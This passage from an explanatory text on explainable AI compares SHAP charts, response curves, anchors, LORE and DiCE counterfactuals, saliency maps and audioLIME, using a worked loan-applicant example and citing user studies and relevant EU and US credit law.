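Waterfall and force plots also show the reference prediction and how the shares add up, but they are busier than bar charts. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether readers benefit from the extra information. Their model predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. They ran two online experiments with 267 and 279 participants, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw one type of chart for one house and another type for a second house, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most; four were about the direction of a feature's influence; and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

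Bar charts and waterfall plots performed about equally. Force plots did worse, but only among people who had not already worked with another chart. Readers also found force plots less informative and took longer to answer questions about feature importance with them.

The coefficients of the researchers' regression imply that an average participant had about an 87% chance of answering an importance question correctly with a bar chart, and 77% with a force plot. With the bar chart, the chance fell to about 44% for questions about direction and 49% for questions about additivity. The kind of question therefore affected accuracy much more than the kind of chart.

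Some of the force plot's disadvantage could have come from design details that are easy to fix. In the follow-up experiment, Collaris and colleagues changed the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where other charts put them. Neither change clearly helped, although the force plot's disadvantage was also less clear in this experiment. Participants' familiarity with charts, enjoyment of hard thinking and knowledge of AI made little difference to how well they did.

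Finding no difference between bar charts and waterfall plots doesn't prove that they work equally well, and the waterfall plot did slightly better on direction and additivity among people who saw it second. Still, its small benefit is unsurprising, because readers can add two bars together without seeing them laid end to end. *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025) reports a pilot in which 11 people classified cases after seeing explanations. Waterfall plots inspired the most confidence but led to 25% correct answers, compared with 40.6% for bar charts. The difference was not statistically significant in this very small group, but it suggests testing whether waterfall plots make people overconfident.

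Participants made the same mistake with all three charts on one of the nine questions, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a feature's share of a prediction doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature did, but 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower house prices. Switching from one of these charts to another won't fix this, because none of them contains the answer.

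### A wider comparison, and what its questions favoured

Response curves do contain it, and Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) included them in a larger comparison in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. They first described 26 displays from 20 software tools using 27 yes-or-no design dimensions, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's influence or whether the display prints a base value. They then chose six displays that together had most of these characteristics and ran a series of surveys with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

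The comparison itself involved 438 of them. Each saw seven loan scenarios from a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, always with the same type of display. The researchers used the same ordering of features and the same contribution values throughout, so the result for LIME reflects its layout rather than its way of computing weights. These were the average scores:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
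|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bars, a table of values and the class probabilities) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a table with coloured rows) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Response curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The top four displays show the size and direction of each feature's influence, and they average 39.0 on comprehension. Readers have to infer both from response curves and anchors, which average 23.5. How much this gap counts against response curves depends heavily on what the study counted as comprehension. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. Contribution charts are designed to answer the last two questions. The final question also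 contributed the most to the total score, accounting for 27.8 of LIME's 41.2 points.

Kaufman and colleagues gave readers of response curves a tutorial that taught them to judge a feature's importance by how far its curve moves the prediction. This measure is reasonable, but it can rank features differently from Shapley shares. If debt runs from 0 to 60, late payments from 0 to 3 and income from 20 to 60, the average distance between the loan applicant's own score and her curve is 17.5 points for debt, 10 for late payments and 5 for income. Her Shapley shares put income second and late payments last, so she could read her curves perfectly and still disagree with her bar chart. Her income curve also doesn't make clear whether income pushes towards approval, because it has no reference applicant to compare her with.

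Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that response curves are not designed to show importance, and that they could not ask questions better suited to curves because the other displays did not contain the answers. If they had asked what the applicant would score with a debt of 40, the ranking might well have been reversed. Most of the participants Xuan and colleagues interviewed could answer such questions from curves. The table is good evidence about which displays help people read contributions, but weak evidence about which display to choose when someone wants to know how a change would affect the prediction.

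A follow-up experiment by Kaufman and colleagues supports the same point. They kept the response curves but printed the model's prediction, and showed each feature's contribution when the reader moved the mouse over its curve. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. People evidently read a printed number more reliably than they infer one from a curve. But the printed numbers were also the answers to the test, so the result supports printing whatever the recipient needs to know and isn't evidence against using curves.

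### Better understanding of a biased model lowered trust in it

The model in these surveys was unfair, giving loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women on test data. People who understood it better tended to trust it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to better understanding making people more aware of the model's bias. In their analysis, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. After they accounted for perceived bias, comprehension was almost unrelated to trust.

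Correlations alone cannot establish that order of events, so they ran three experiments, each comparing two versions of the survey. The version with printed contributions raised comprehension, but it also raised perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. In the fairness experiment, the design of the display stayed the same, but some participants saw a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. They perceived 0.33 standard deviations less bias, and their trust was 0.44 higher. Trust therefore followed the model's actual fairness, as one would hope with a clear display.

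In the remaining experiment, which had a more troubling result, everyone saw the biased model in one of two displays. One showed a response curve when the reader pointed at a feature, and the other left out the axes to simplify the chart. With the curves, perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower and trust was 0.20 higher, while comprehension hardly differed. A lender could therefore make a biased model seem fairer by choosing one accurate chart over another.

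These effects are modest, and the bias was one people readily look for. Some participants judged even the fair model discriminatory because its features included sex and age. People also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan. Still, designers should not count higher trust as a sign that a chart works, because a good chart ought to lower trust in an unfair model.

### Adding context and removing clutter

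A designer who has chosen to show contributions can improve the chart by adding context. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) proposes three kinds and tries them in an interface that explains car insurance prices. Information about the system covers how to read the chart and includes a warning that it applies only to the reader's own case. In the information about the domain, experts explain why the model uses each feature. Information about outside factors covers, for example, details that the company collects but the model ignores. The loan applicant's chart could include notes that the lender asks for her phone number but does not score it, and that her shares compare her with an applicant who scored 55.

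The researchers also let people explore by changing how the interface displayed the features and viewing examples of how the price would change if one feature had a different value. Eighty people took part, using four versions of the interface. Adding context made them more satisfied, but its effect on their understanding fell just short of statistical significance. Exploration also raised satisfaction, and combining it with context brought no further gain. More recently, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reported that generated text beside a SHAP chart made laypeople feel that they understood it better, while experts saw little difference between generic text and text written for the context. Both studies provide stronger evidence that people felt better informed than that they understood more.

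Cunha and three visualisation researchers made charts for a loan model that add another kind of context. For each feature, a histogram shows the values in the training data, and a dashed line marks the applicant's own value. This would show the applicant whether a debt of 50 is unusual, which her three bars don't show. Another chart marks where the model's past predictions were right and wrong.

Each addition gives the reader more to take in. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure that burden and limit it. They worked with generalised additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per feature, so that the curves together are a complete picture of the model. Drawing on research into how people read graphs, they assumed that readers break a curve into pieces wherever it changes from rising to falling or back. A curve with $t$ such turning points counts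 as $t+1$ pieces, and the effort of reading a whole display is

$$\text{load} \propto \sum_i (t_i + 1) + \alpha L + \beta B$$

The sum covers the curved graphs, $L$ is the number of straight-line graphs, and $B$ is the number of features shown only as a dot on a stalk in a shared chart. Abdul and colleagues estimated the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the time people took to read and memorise such displays. Their algorithm then smooths, straightens or drops curves, and is designed to lose as little accuracy as possible. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the evaluation tested how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases. It involved 398 users. Abdul and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce the load without losing accuracy, or improve accuracy without adding to the load. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) took up the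 same idea in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studying how the number of peaks and troughs relates to the effort that 57 participants reported.

A simplified chart can be accurate on average and still lose a detail that decides one person's case. The applicant's debt curve never turns upwards, so it counts as a single piece and is already easy to read. If a designer replaced it with a straight line from 75 at no debt to 35 at a debt of 60 thousand, the line would cross the pass mark at 37.5 thousand. The applicant would think she had to pay off 12.5 thousand, when 10 thousand is enough.

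Bar charts carry a similar risk. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how end users read explanations, suggested hiding features whose scores fall below a cut-off. A cut-off of 10 points would remove late payments from the applicant's chart, even though correcting one of them would get her the loan. It seems safer to hide features only after checking that none of them could reverse the decision.

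### Which chart to use, and how to tell when someone misreads it

The right chart depends on what the recipient wants to know. To show what counted for and against a decision, the best default is a bar chart with printed values and a named reference. A waterfall plot is worth its extra complexity when the reader has to check how the shares add up, as an auditor might. Force plots provide no answers that the other two lack, and people who had not seen such charts before did worse with them, so there is little reason to use one unless space is very short. Only the response curve shows what would happen if one feature changed, and it should include the recipient's own position and the pass mark. The refused applicant should see her debt curve first. A loan officer who also has to explain the refusal needs the bar chart beside it.

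In the surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, people's own sense of how well they understood the model was only loosely related to their scores, with a correlation of 0.33. To find out whether a chart has worked, it is better to ask recipients what they would do next, or what they would expect after a particular change, and to allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Several replies show that someone has misread the chart:

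- **"Debt has the longest bar, so that's the thing to work on."** A long bar does not mean that a change will pay off most. One participant in *EUCA* decided to concentrate on diet rather than exercise because body weight had the higher score.
- **"With only my late payments against me, I'd have scored 47.5."** She has taken a corner of the waterfall plot for a score that the model would give.
- **"My income bar is red, so my income is too low."** SHAP uses red for shares that raise the score. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues found this colouring counter-intuitive too.
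- **"My income curve is flat, so income didn't matter."** It is flat only from 40 upwards, and an income of 30 would have cost her 10 points.
- **"My sister owes 50 as well, so she'll score 40."** The debt curve belongs to the applicant alone, and her sister would score 60 with the same income and no late payments.

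## Stating rules and showing what would change the outcome

A response curve shows the refused applicant every score she could get by changing one feature, but she has to find the part that matters herself. Rules and counterfactual explanations give her that part in a sentence. A rule states conditions that were enough for the refusal: "We turn down anyone with a debt above 40 thousand and at least two late payments." A counterfactual explanation describes an application that would have passed: "With a debt of 40 thousand, you would have got the loan."

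### Conditions that settle the prediction

LIME's weights don't show where they stop applying. If a classifier of film reviews treats "not bad" as praise, LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could then expect "not" to count as praise in "not good" as well. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explaining a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that includes the conditions under which it applies. In this example, the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the classifier almost always predicts a positive review. The rule doesn't cover reviews missing one or both words.

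Two numbers describe such a rule. Take a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of altered copies $z$ of the case $x$, as LIME does. The precision of a rule $A$ is the share of the copies satisfying it that get the same prediction as the case, and its coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy it:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

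An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that has a precision of at least $\tau$, a threshold Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the highest coverage, meaning it applies to the most other cases.

The eight mixed applicants from the first section can serve as the copies, each counted equally. The lender refuses three of them.

| Rule | Copies covered | Refusals among them | Precision | Coverage |
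|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 100% |
| income above 40 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| at least 2 late payments | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| debt above 40 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| debt above 40, income above 40 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| debt above 40, at least 2 late payments | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |

The search starts with an empty rule and tests each condition alone. Debt gives the highest precision, so the search keeps it and tries adding a second condition. Adding late payments raises the precision to 100%, and the search stops. With a threshold of 0.7, it would have stopped one step earlier, at a rule that is wrong for one in four of the copies it covers.

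Neither condition is enough alone. The neighbour with a debt of 50 and no late payments scored 60, and someone with two late payments, an income of 42 and a debt of 30 would also score 60. When both conditions hold, income adds at most 40 points, debt takes off more than 20 and late payments take off at least 20, so the score stays below 45. The rule therefore holds throughout the loan model, not only among the eight copies.

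For a real model, the software has to estimate precision from samples, and every sample requires a run of the model. It keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate rule. It repeatedly samples from the rule with the best estimate and from whichever other rule has the highest upper limit, until the first rule's lower limit is no more than a small tolerance below the second's upper limit. Adding one condition at a time can lock in a poor early choice, so the full version keeps ten rules from each round to the next. It accepts a rule only when there is 95% confidence that the precision reaches the threshold, and returns the accepted rule with the highest coverage. Each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes.

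They also tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. After seeing one explanation, the students predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and could answer "I don't know". On census data about incomes, students with an anchor made predictions for only 43% of the cases but were right every time, while those with LIME made predictions for 89% and were right 68% of the time. On data about people released from prison, about 98% of both groups' predictions were right, but those with LIME made more than twice as many. After a second explanation, the groups' predictions were about equally accurate on the income data (87% with anchors and 90% with LIME), but those made with anchors were much more accurate on the prison data (96% against 73%). Anchors didn't always make people more accurate, but they did make people answer "I don't know" more often.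 They were also quicker to use, at about 13 seconds per prediction on the income data, compared with 28 for LIME. Anchors scored low in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, but that survey asked mainly about the influence of single features.

Rules become clumsy near the border between two outcomes. The income model classed one man as a "high earner" with a probability of only 57%, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, his occupation and an age between 28 and 37. A reader could learn little from such a long rule except that the prediction was fragile.

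An anchor also does not show how to change the outcome. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 50 and two late payments satisfies the same rule. With one fewer late payment she would score 40, and with a debt of 40 she would score 45. In either case she would no longer meet the rule's conditions, but she still would not get the loan.

### A rule and a way out from the same tree

A rule and a counterfactual produced by separate programs might contradict each other, because each would rest on its own approximation. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which derives both from one surrogate model, a small decision tree.

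LORE first uses a genetic algorithm to make altered copies of the case. It starts with identical copies, and in each of ten generations it swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and favours copies that are close to the case and get the wanted prediction. One run produces copies with the same outcome as the case and another produces copies with the opposite outcome, usually 1,000 in all. The copies are therefore concentrated near the border between the outcomes, where LIME's random copies may be sparse. LORE then fits the tree to these copies and the model's decisions about them.

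For the loan applicant, the tree might first check whether the debt is above 40. A debt of 40 or less leads to approval. With a higher debt, two or more late payments lead to refusal, and fewer lead to approval. The applicant's own path through the tree is her rule, and it matches the anchor. To find counterfactuals, LORE searches the paths that end in approval and keeps those with the fewest conditions that she fails to meet. There are two, and she fails one condition on each, a debt of at most 40 on the first and fewer than two late payments on the second.

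The answers agree with each other because they come from the same tree, but they may disagree with the model. This tree would approve someone with her income, a debt of 51 and one late payment, but the lender scores that person at 49.5 and refuses them. When Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on German credit data, the tree matched the model's decision on the case being explained 92.5% of the time. In the remaining 7.5% of cases, the tree explained a decision the model had not made. A designer can catch such errors with little computation by running the original model on the case and on every counterfactual before showing them.

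*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses LIME's altered copies of the input but fits a regression tree to them instead of a linear model. A single tree can cover several classes at once. It can be drawn as a picture or used to produce feature importances, a rule, similar examples, answers to what-if questions, and counterfactuals. The software checks how closely the tree imitates the model and deepens it until the match is close enough. It then replaces the estimate in each leaf (the end of a path) with the model's own prediction for the least altered copy that reaches that leaf.

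After this step, the rules and counterfactuals taken from the tree's paths match the model exactly, as long as each string of ones and zeros stands for exactly one input. Deleted words and greyed-out image patches meet this condition, but binned numbers do not, because a bin such as "35 to 60" contains many debts. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that a suitable encoding for numerical tables is hard to find. In the loan example, each feature has only two possible values, so a tree with eight leaves could reproduce all eight scores. But the tree would cover only debts of 30 and 50 thousand, so the applicant would be advised to pay off 20 thousand when 10 thousand is enough.

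### The nearest application that would have passed

A program can avoid surrogates altogether and search the model itself for a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box (2017)* set out the formula on which much later work builds. For a case $x$ and a wanted prediction $y'$, it looks for the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

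The first term measures how far the new prediction is from the target, and $d$ measures how much the input has changed. In practice, the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to penalize missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the prediction is close enough.

Distance needs a common unit for thousands of debt and numbers of late payments. The paper divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value:

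$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose this spread is 15 thousand for debt and 1 for late payments. Two changes to a single feature would get the applicant her loan:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 50 to 40 | 55 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |
| Late payments from 2 to 1 | 50 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

Changing her debt gives the closer counterfactual, and the anchor rules out any closer one. Every application that meets both of the anchor's conditions is rejected, so any successful version of hers must break at least one of them.

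Yet the formula would usually pick the late payments. A score of 50 hits the target exactly, while a score of 55 misses by 5 points and incurs a penalty of $25\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.013, that penalty outweighs the shorter distance, even though the applicant doesn't mind passing by 5 points. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, noticed this flaw and replaced the squared term with a loss that falls to zero once the prediction is safely past the threshold.

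### Which change can she make?

The distance of 0.67 reflects how widely debts vary across people, not how easily this applicant could pay hers off. She can pay off 10 thousand if she has savings or time. One of her late payments can be removed only if the lender recorded it by mistake, but in that case she only needs to write a letter to correct it, so she should try that first. The lender can't tell from its data which situation she is in, so it makes sense to show her both changes, with the debt worded as something to pay down and the late payment as something to check.

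Mothilal and colleagues built software for such cases, called DiCE, which produces several counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i,x) - \lambda_2\,\det(\mathbf{K}), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The new last term rewards variety. When two counterfactuals are nearly the same, so are the rows of the matrix $\mathbf{K}$, and its determinant is close to zero. With the distances used above, the applicant's two options are 1.67 apart and give a determinant of 0.86. "Reduce your debt to 40" and "reduce your debt to 39" give 0.12, so this term favors the more varied pair.

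DiCE also lets the user set limits on each feature or list the features that may change. If she marks late payments as fixed, only the debt can change. Once DiCE has found changes that produce the new outcome, it tries to undo any that aren't needed. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a baseline, and defines the aim, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, as changes that are minimal and actionable.

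A counterfactual can respect all these limits and still describe a person who could not exist. The problem is worst with image classifiers, where a barely visible change to the pixels may flip the label. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one. In tabular data, a program that changes features one by one may suggest an unlikely combination, such as a higher degree at a younger age. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), which proposes a rival method that moves in small steps, reports that DiCE almost always found a valid counterfactual but sometimes placed it away from the real data. On credit-card data with a simple model, the path to DiCE's counterfactual was nearly five times as long as the rival method's path.

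These formulas don't necessarily match how people judge the changes they must make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot in which common quality measures clearly conflicted with users' preferences. Follow-up interviews with 43 people were designed to test a more personal distance, which weights each feature by how hard that person finds it to change. A lender could apply this by asking the applicant one extra question, about how hard each feature is to change, before computing anything.

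### Ranges work better than single values

"A debt of 40" is a point, which gives one value per feature and doesn't show what happens above or below it. A region gives a range for each feature. For the applicant, it could be "a debt of at most 40, an income of at least 35 and no more than two late payments". Everyone within these limits scores at least 50, so the region also shows how much income she could lose and still reach that score.

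VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared points with regions in a study of 252 people who played the part of loan applicants. The model used four features, including income and loan size. Each participant saw only points or only regions, presented as a table of numbers, as sentences or as marks on number lines. They answered four questions about which change would most likely win approval, four about whether a new application would be approved, and four about which feature of an approved application could cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

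People who saw regions got 9.24 of the twelve questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points, and they did better on all three kinds of question. Whether the explanations were shown as tables, sentences or number lines made no detectable difference to understanding. However, participants who saw number lines took about 6 minutes to answer the questions, while those who read sentences took a little over 8.

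Participants' accounts suggest why the points did badly. With points, 45 of 125 people judged a new application by how close it looked to the example, although nobody had told them how close it had to be. By that reasoning, the applicant could stop paying at a debt of 41 and fail again. With regions, 59 of 127 checked whether the values fell inside the ranges. Regions did better partly because they give more information, since a point alone can't answer a question about which feature is nearest its limit. Applicants need that information, so this hardly weakens the case for using regions. However, the software must be able to guarantee that everything in the region passes, and VanNostrand and colleagues note that LORE's rules come without such a guarantee.

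Showing people several counterfactuals also helps them understand a system. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presented loan counterfactuals on cards, and people who saw several understood the system better than people who saw one, both on a test and by their own account.

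Neither comparison shows how much a counterfactual helps compared with no explanation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 participants estimate house prices with help from a model. Participants received no explanation, importance scores, point counterfactuals or ranges. Only the group given ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the group given no explanation, and only that group left the decision to the model significantly more often. The researchers found no significant difference between the explanation types, although in their abstract they call ranges superior to the other explanations. None of the explanations made participants better at later predicting the model's estimates without its help.

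This suggests that people use a counterfactual well while it is in front of them but may learn little about the model from it. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021), an older study, is consistent with this. It gave people advice about insulin doses for diabetes, explained with either contrastive rules or contrastive examples. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither form improved their decisions compared with no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. A lender who wants an applicant to know what to do next can reasonably choose a counterfactual, but a hospital that wants doctors to notice a model's mistakes has much less reason to choose one.

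*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that explanations people could act on improved their performance more than empty ones that only sounded like explanations. Both groups were equally satisfied with the system, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown which explanations helped more.

### What a counterfactual takes for granted

A sentence such as "with a debt of 40 thousand you would have got the loan" doesn't show the applicant the choices behind it. The change in debt ranked nearest because the spread of debt was 15. Had the spread been below 10, the change in late payments would have ranked nearest. Interviews by Xuan and colleagues showed that readers also tend to assume the features that changed are the ones that mattered most. The lender's best response is to rely less on the ranking, either by letting the applicant set her own weights or by showing both changes without calling either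 the nearest. The sentence is true whatever the spread, since it reports what the model returned and makes no claim about causes in the world.

The number of valid answers is a harder problem, because whoever picks among them can steer the recipient. A lender could show a rejected applicant only changes in debt and income, even if a change of race would also have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* points out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Offering several varied answers helps the applicant find a change she can make, and the study with the cards suggests that people can cope with more than one. But a lender can still filter the list, so an auditor should run the search with the protected features free to change, and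 also test the model on many people.

A change that satisfies the formula can also fail in practice. Suppose the applicant sells her car to pay off 10 thousand, can no longer reach her job, and takes a nearer one that pays 34. Her score is then 45 + 34 − 20 − 10 = 49, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was based on her income staying the same. Mothilal and colleagues accept that their method does not account for such connections, and propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules. That works for age and education, where everyone knows the rule, but nobody had a rule linking this applicant's car to her income. The region would have served her better, because it showed that she needed an income of at least 35.

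No filter helps if the lender retrains the model while she is saving, because DiCE assumes that the model stays the same. Only the lender can fix this, for example by promising to honour its stated conditions for a year. Without such a promise, the lender should tell her that the explanation describes the decision already made and doesn't guarantee the next one.

### What the law asks for

European data-protection law now comes close to requiring counterfactual explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible,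 so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

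Telling the loan applicant "with a debt of 40 thousand you would have passed" closely follows the court's suggestion. The formula itself would be a poor substitute, even though it is short. The judgment does not require counterfactuals, and a single counterfactual might not be enough to explain the procedure.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require a chart, rule or counterfactual, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on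 AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Credit scoring is in the first group. Since Article 86 depends on a system's high-risk status, the applicant can't safely count on it before December 2027.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, instead requires a lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender may not say merely that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender may, for example, choose the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or just above the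 pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. Both methods measure contributions from a reference group, much like the bars in her chart, and the choice of group can change the reasons she receives.

Her notice could therefore satisfy the rule on reasons by listing "too much debt" and "late payments". It must not list her income, which raised her score. Regulation B does not require the lender to add that paying off 10 thousand would have been enough.

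## Explaining with examples, named concepts and sounds

Rules and counterfactuals suit the loan model because the applicant knows what debt and income are. The features of a photograph are pixels, and a counterfactual that listed 300 pixels with their new brightness values would be correct but useless. A heat map highlights a region instead, but it doesn't show which property of that region the model used. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the example of a map that highlights an animal's ears. The model may be relying on the ears' pointed shape or on their narrow base, and the map looks the same either way.

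Lighting and contrast can affect a prediction, but a heatmap can't show this because they are properties of the whole image. A heatmap also can't highlight a missing feature, so when a classifier fails to recognise a horse, the map for "horse" is often nearly blank.

### What people learn from heat maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them. Half also saw saliency maps for those 12 images. Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't.

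The maps did change what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 84% of the features listed by people who saw maps and 55% of those listed by people who didn't. But noticing a feature in one picture isn't enough to predict how much it will affect the network's answer on the next. Participants also expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these deliberately difficult images.

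Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,150 people, and found that the value of a heat map depends on the task. Participants studied a classifier's predictions in three short sessions, then predicted its output for new images without seeing explanations. With huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, people who had learnt from Grad-CAM heat maps were right 84% of the time after the last session, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. With two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins, people who had learnt from the best method were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those without maps. With kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods helped.

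Colin and colleagues think this happened because the maps highlighted much the same parts on both kinds of fox. Snow and grass look different, so a viewer who knows where to look can work out the rest, but two fox faces look alike. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. With only three tasks, that pattern could have other causes. A designer can still do a simple check by covering everything except the highlighted region and seeing whether people can tell the classes apart.

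### Better pieces for LIME

Two of the variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues change the pieces that LIME switches on and off. LIME's usual image patches can cut a dog in half or join its ear to the wall behind it. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, instead use a model such as Segment Anything, which can outline whole objects and their parts. Their method, DSEG-LIME, has four steps:

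1. Segment Anything outlines everything it can find, and the software discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
2. The software arranges the remaining segments in a tree by calculating how much of each segment $s_2$ lies inside another segment $s_1$, which is $|s_1 \cap s_2| / |s_2|$. If a car covers 10,000 pixels and its windscreen 1,000, all of the windscreen lies inside the car but only a tenth of the car lies inside the windscreen. The windscreen therefore becomes a branch of the car.
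3. The software takes the segments at the top of the tree, adds any leftover pixels to the nearest one, and runs LIME on them.
4. If the user wants more detail, the software splits the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

A recipient can first see that the car mattered, then ask whether it was the doors or the windscreen. Removing the segments that DSEG-LIME highlighted changed the classifier's prediction for 72 of 100 images, compared with 33 to 44 for four older ways of dividing the picture. But DSEG-LIME's highlighted areas were somewhat larger, which makes this test easier to pass.

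The researchers also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16 and the next best method 3.25. These ratings show that people prefer whole objects to fragments, but not that they understood the classifier better. A neat outline may even hide a problem, because Segment Anything draws it and the classifier may have used only a patch of fur inside it. The main experiments stopped at the third step, so they don't show whether adjusting the level of detail helps anyone. Knab and colleagues warn that the method may do worse where recognising the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge.

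Sound is harder to divide into regions. Software often represents a recording as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. Earlier versions of LIME for music highlighted rectangles on the spectrogram. But a voice and a guitar can occupy the same rectangle, one instrument's sound can be scattered across many rectangles, and few listeners could tell what a rectangle sounds like.

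*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses a program to split a recording into sources such as piano, drums, vocals and bass, then cuts each source into time segments. LIME switches these pieces on and off, so one altered copy might contain only drums and bass. The recipient can play the pieces with the largest weights. For a song a model tagged "female vocalist", the top three pieces all contained the woman's voice.

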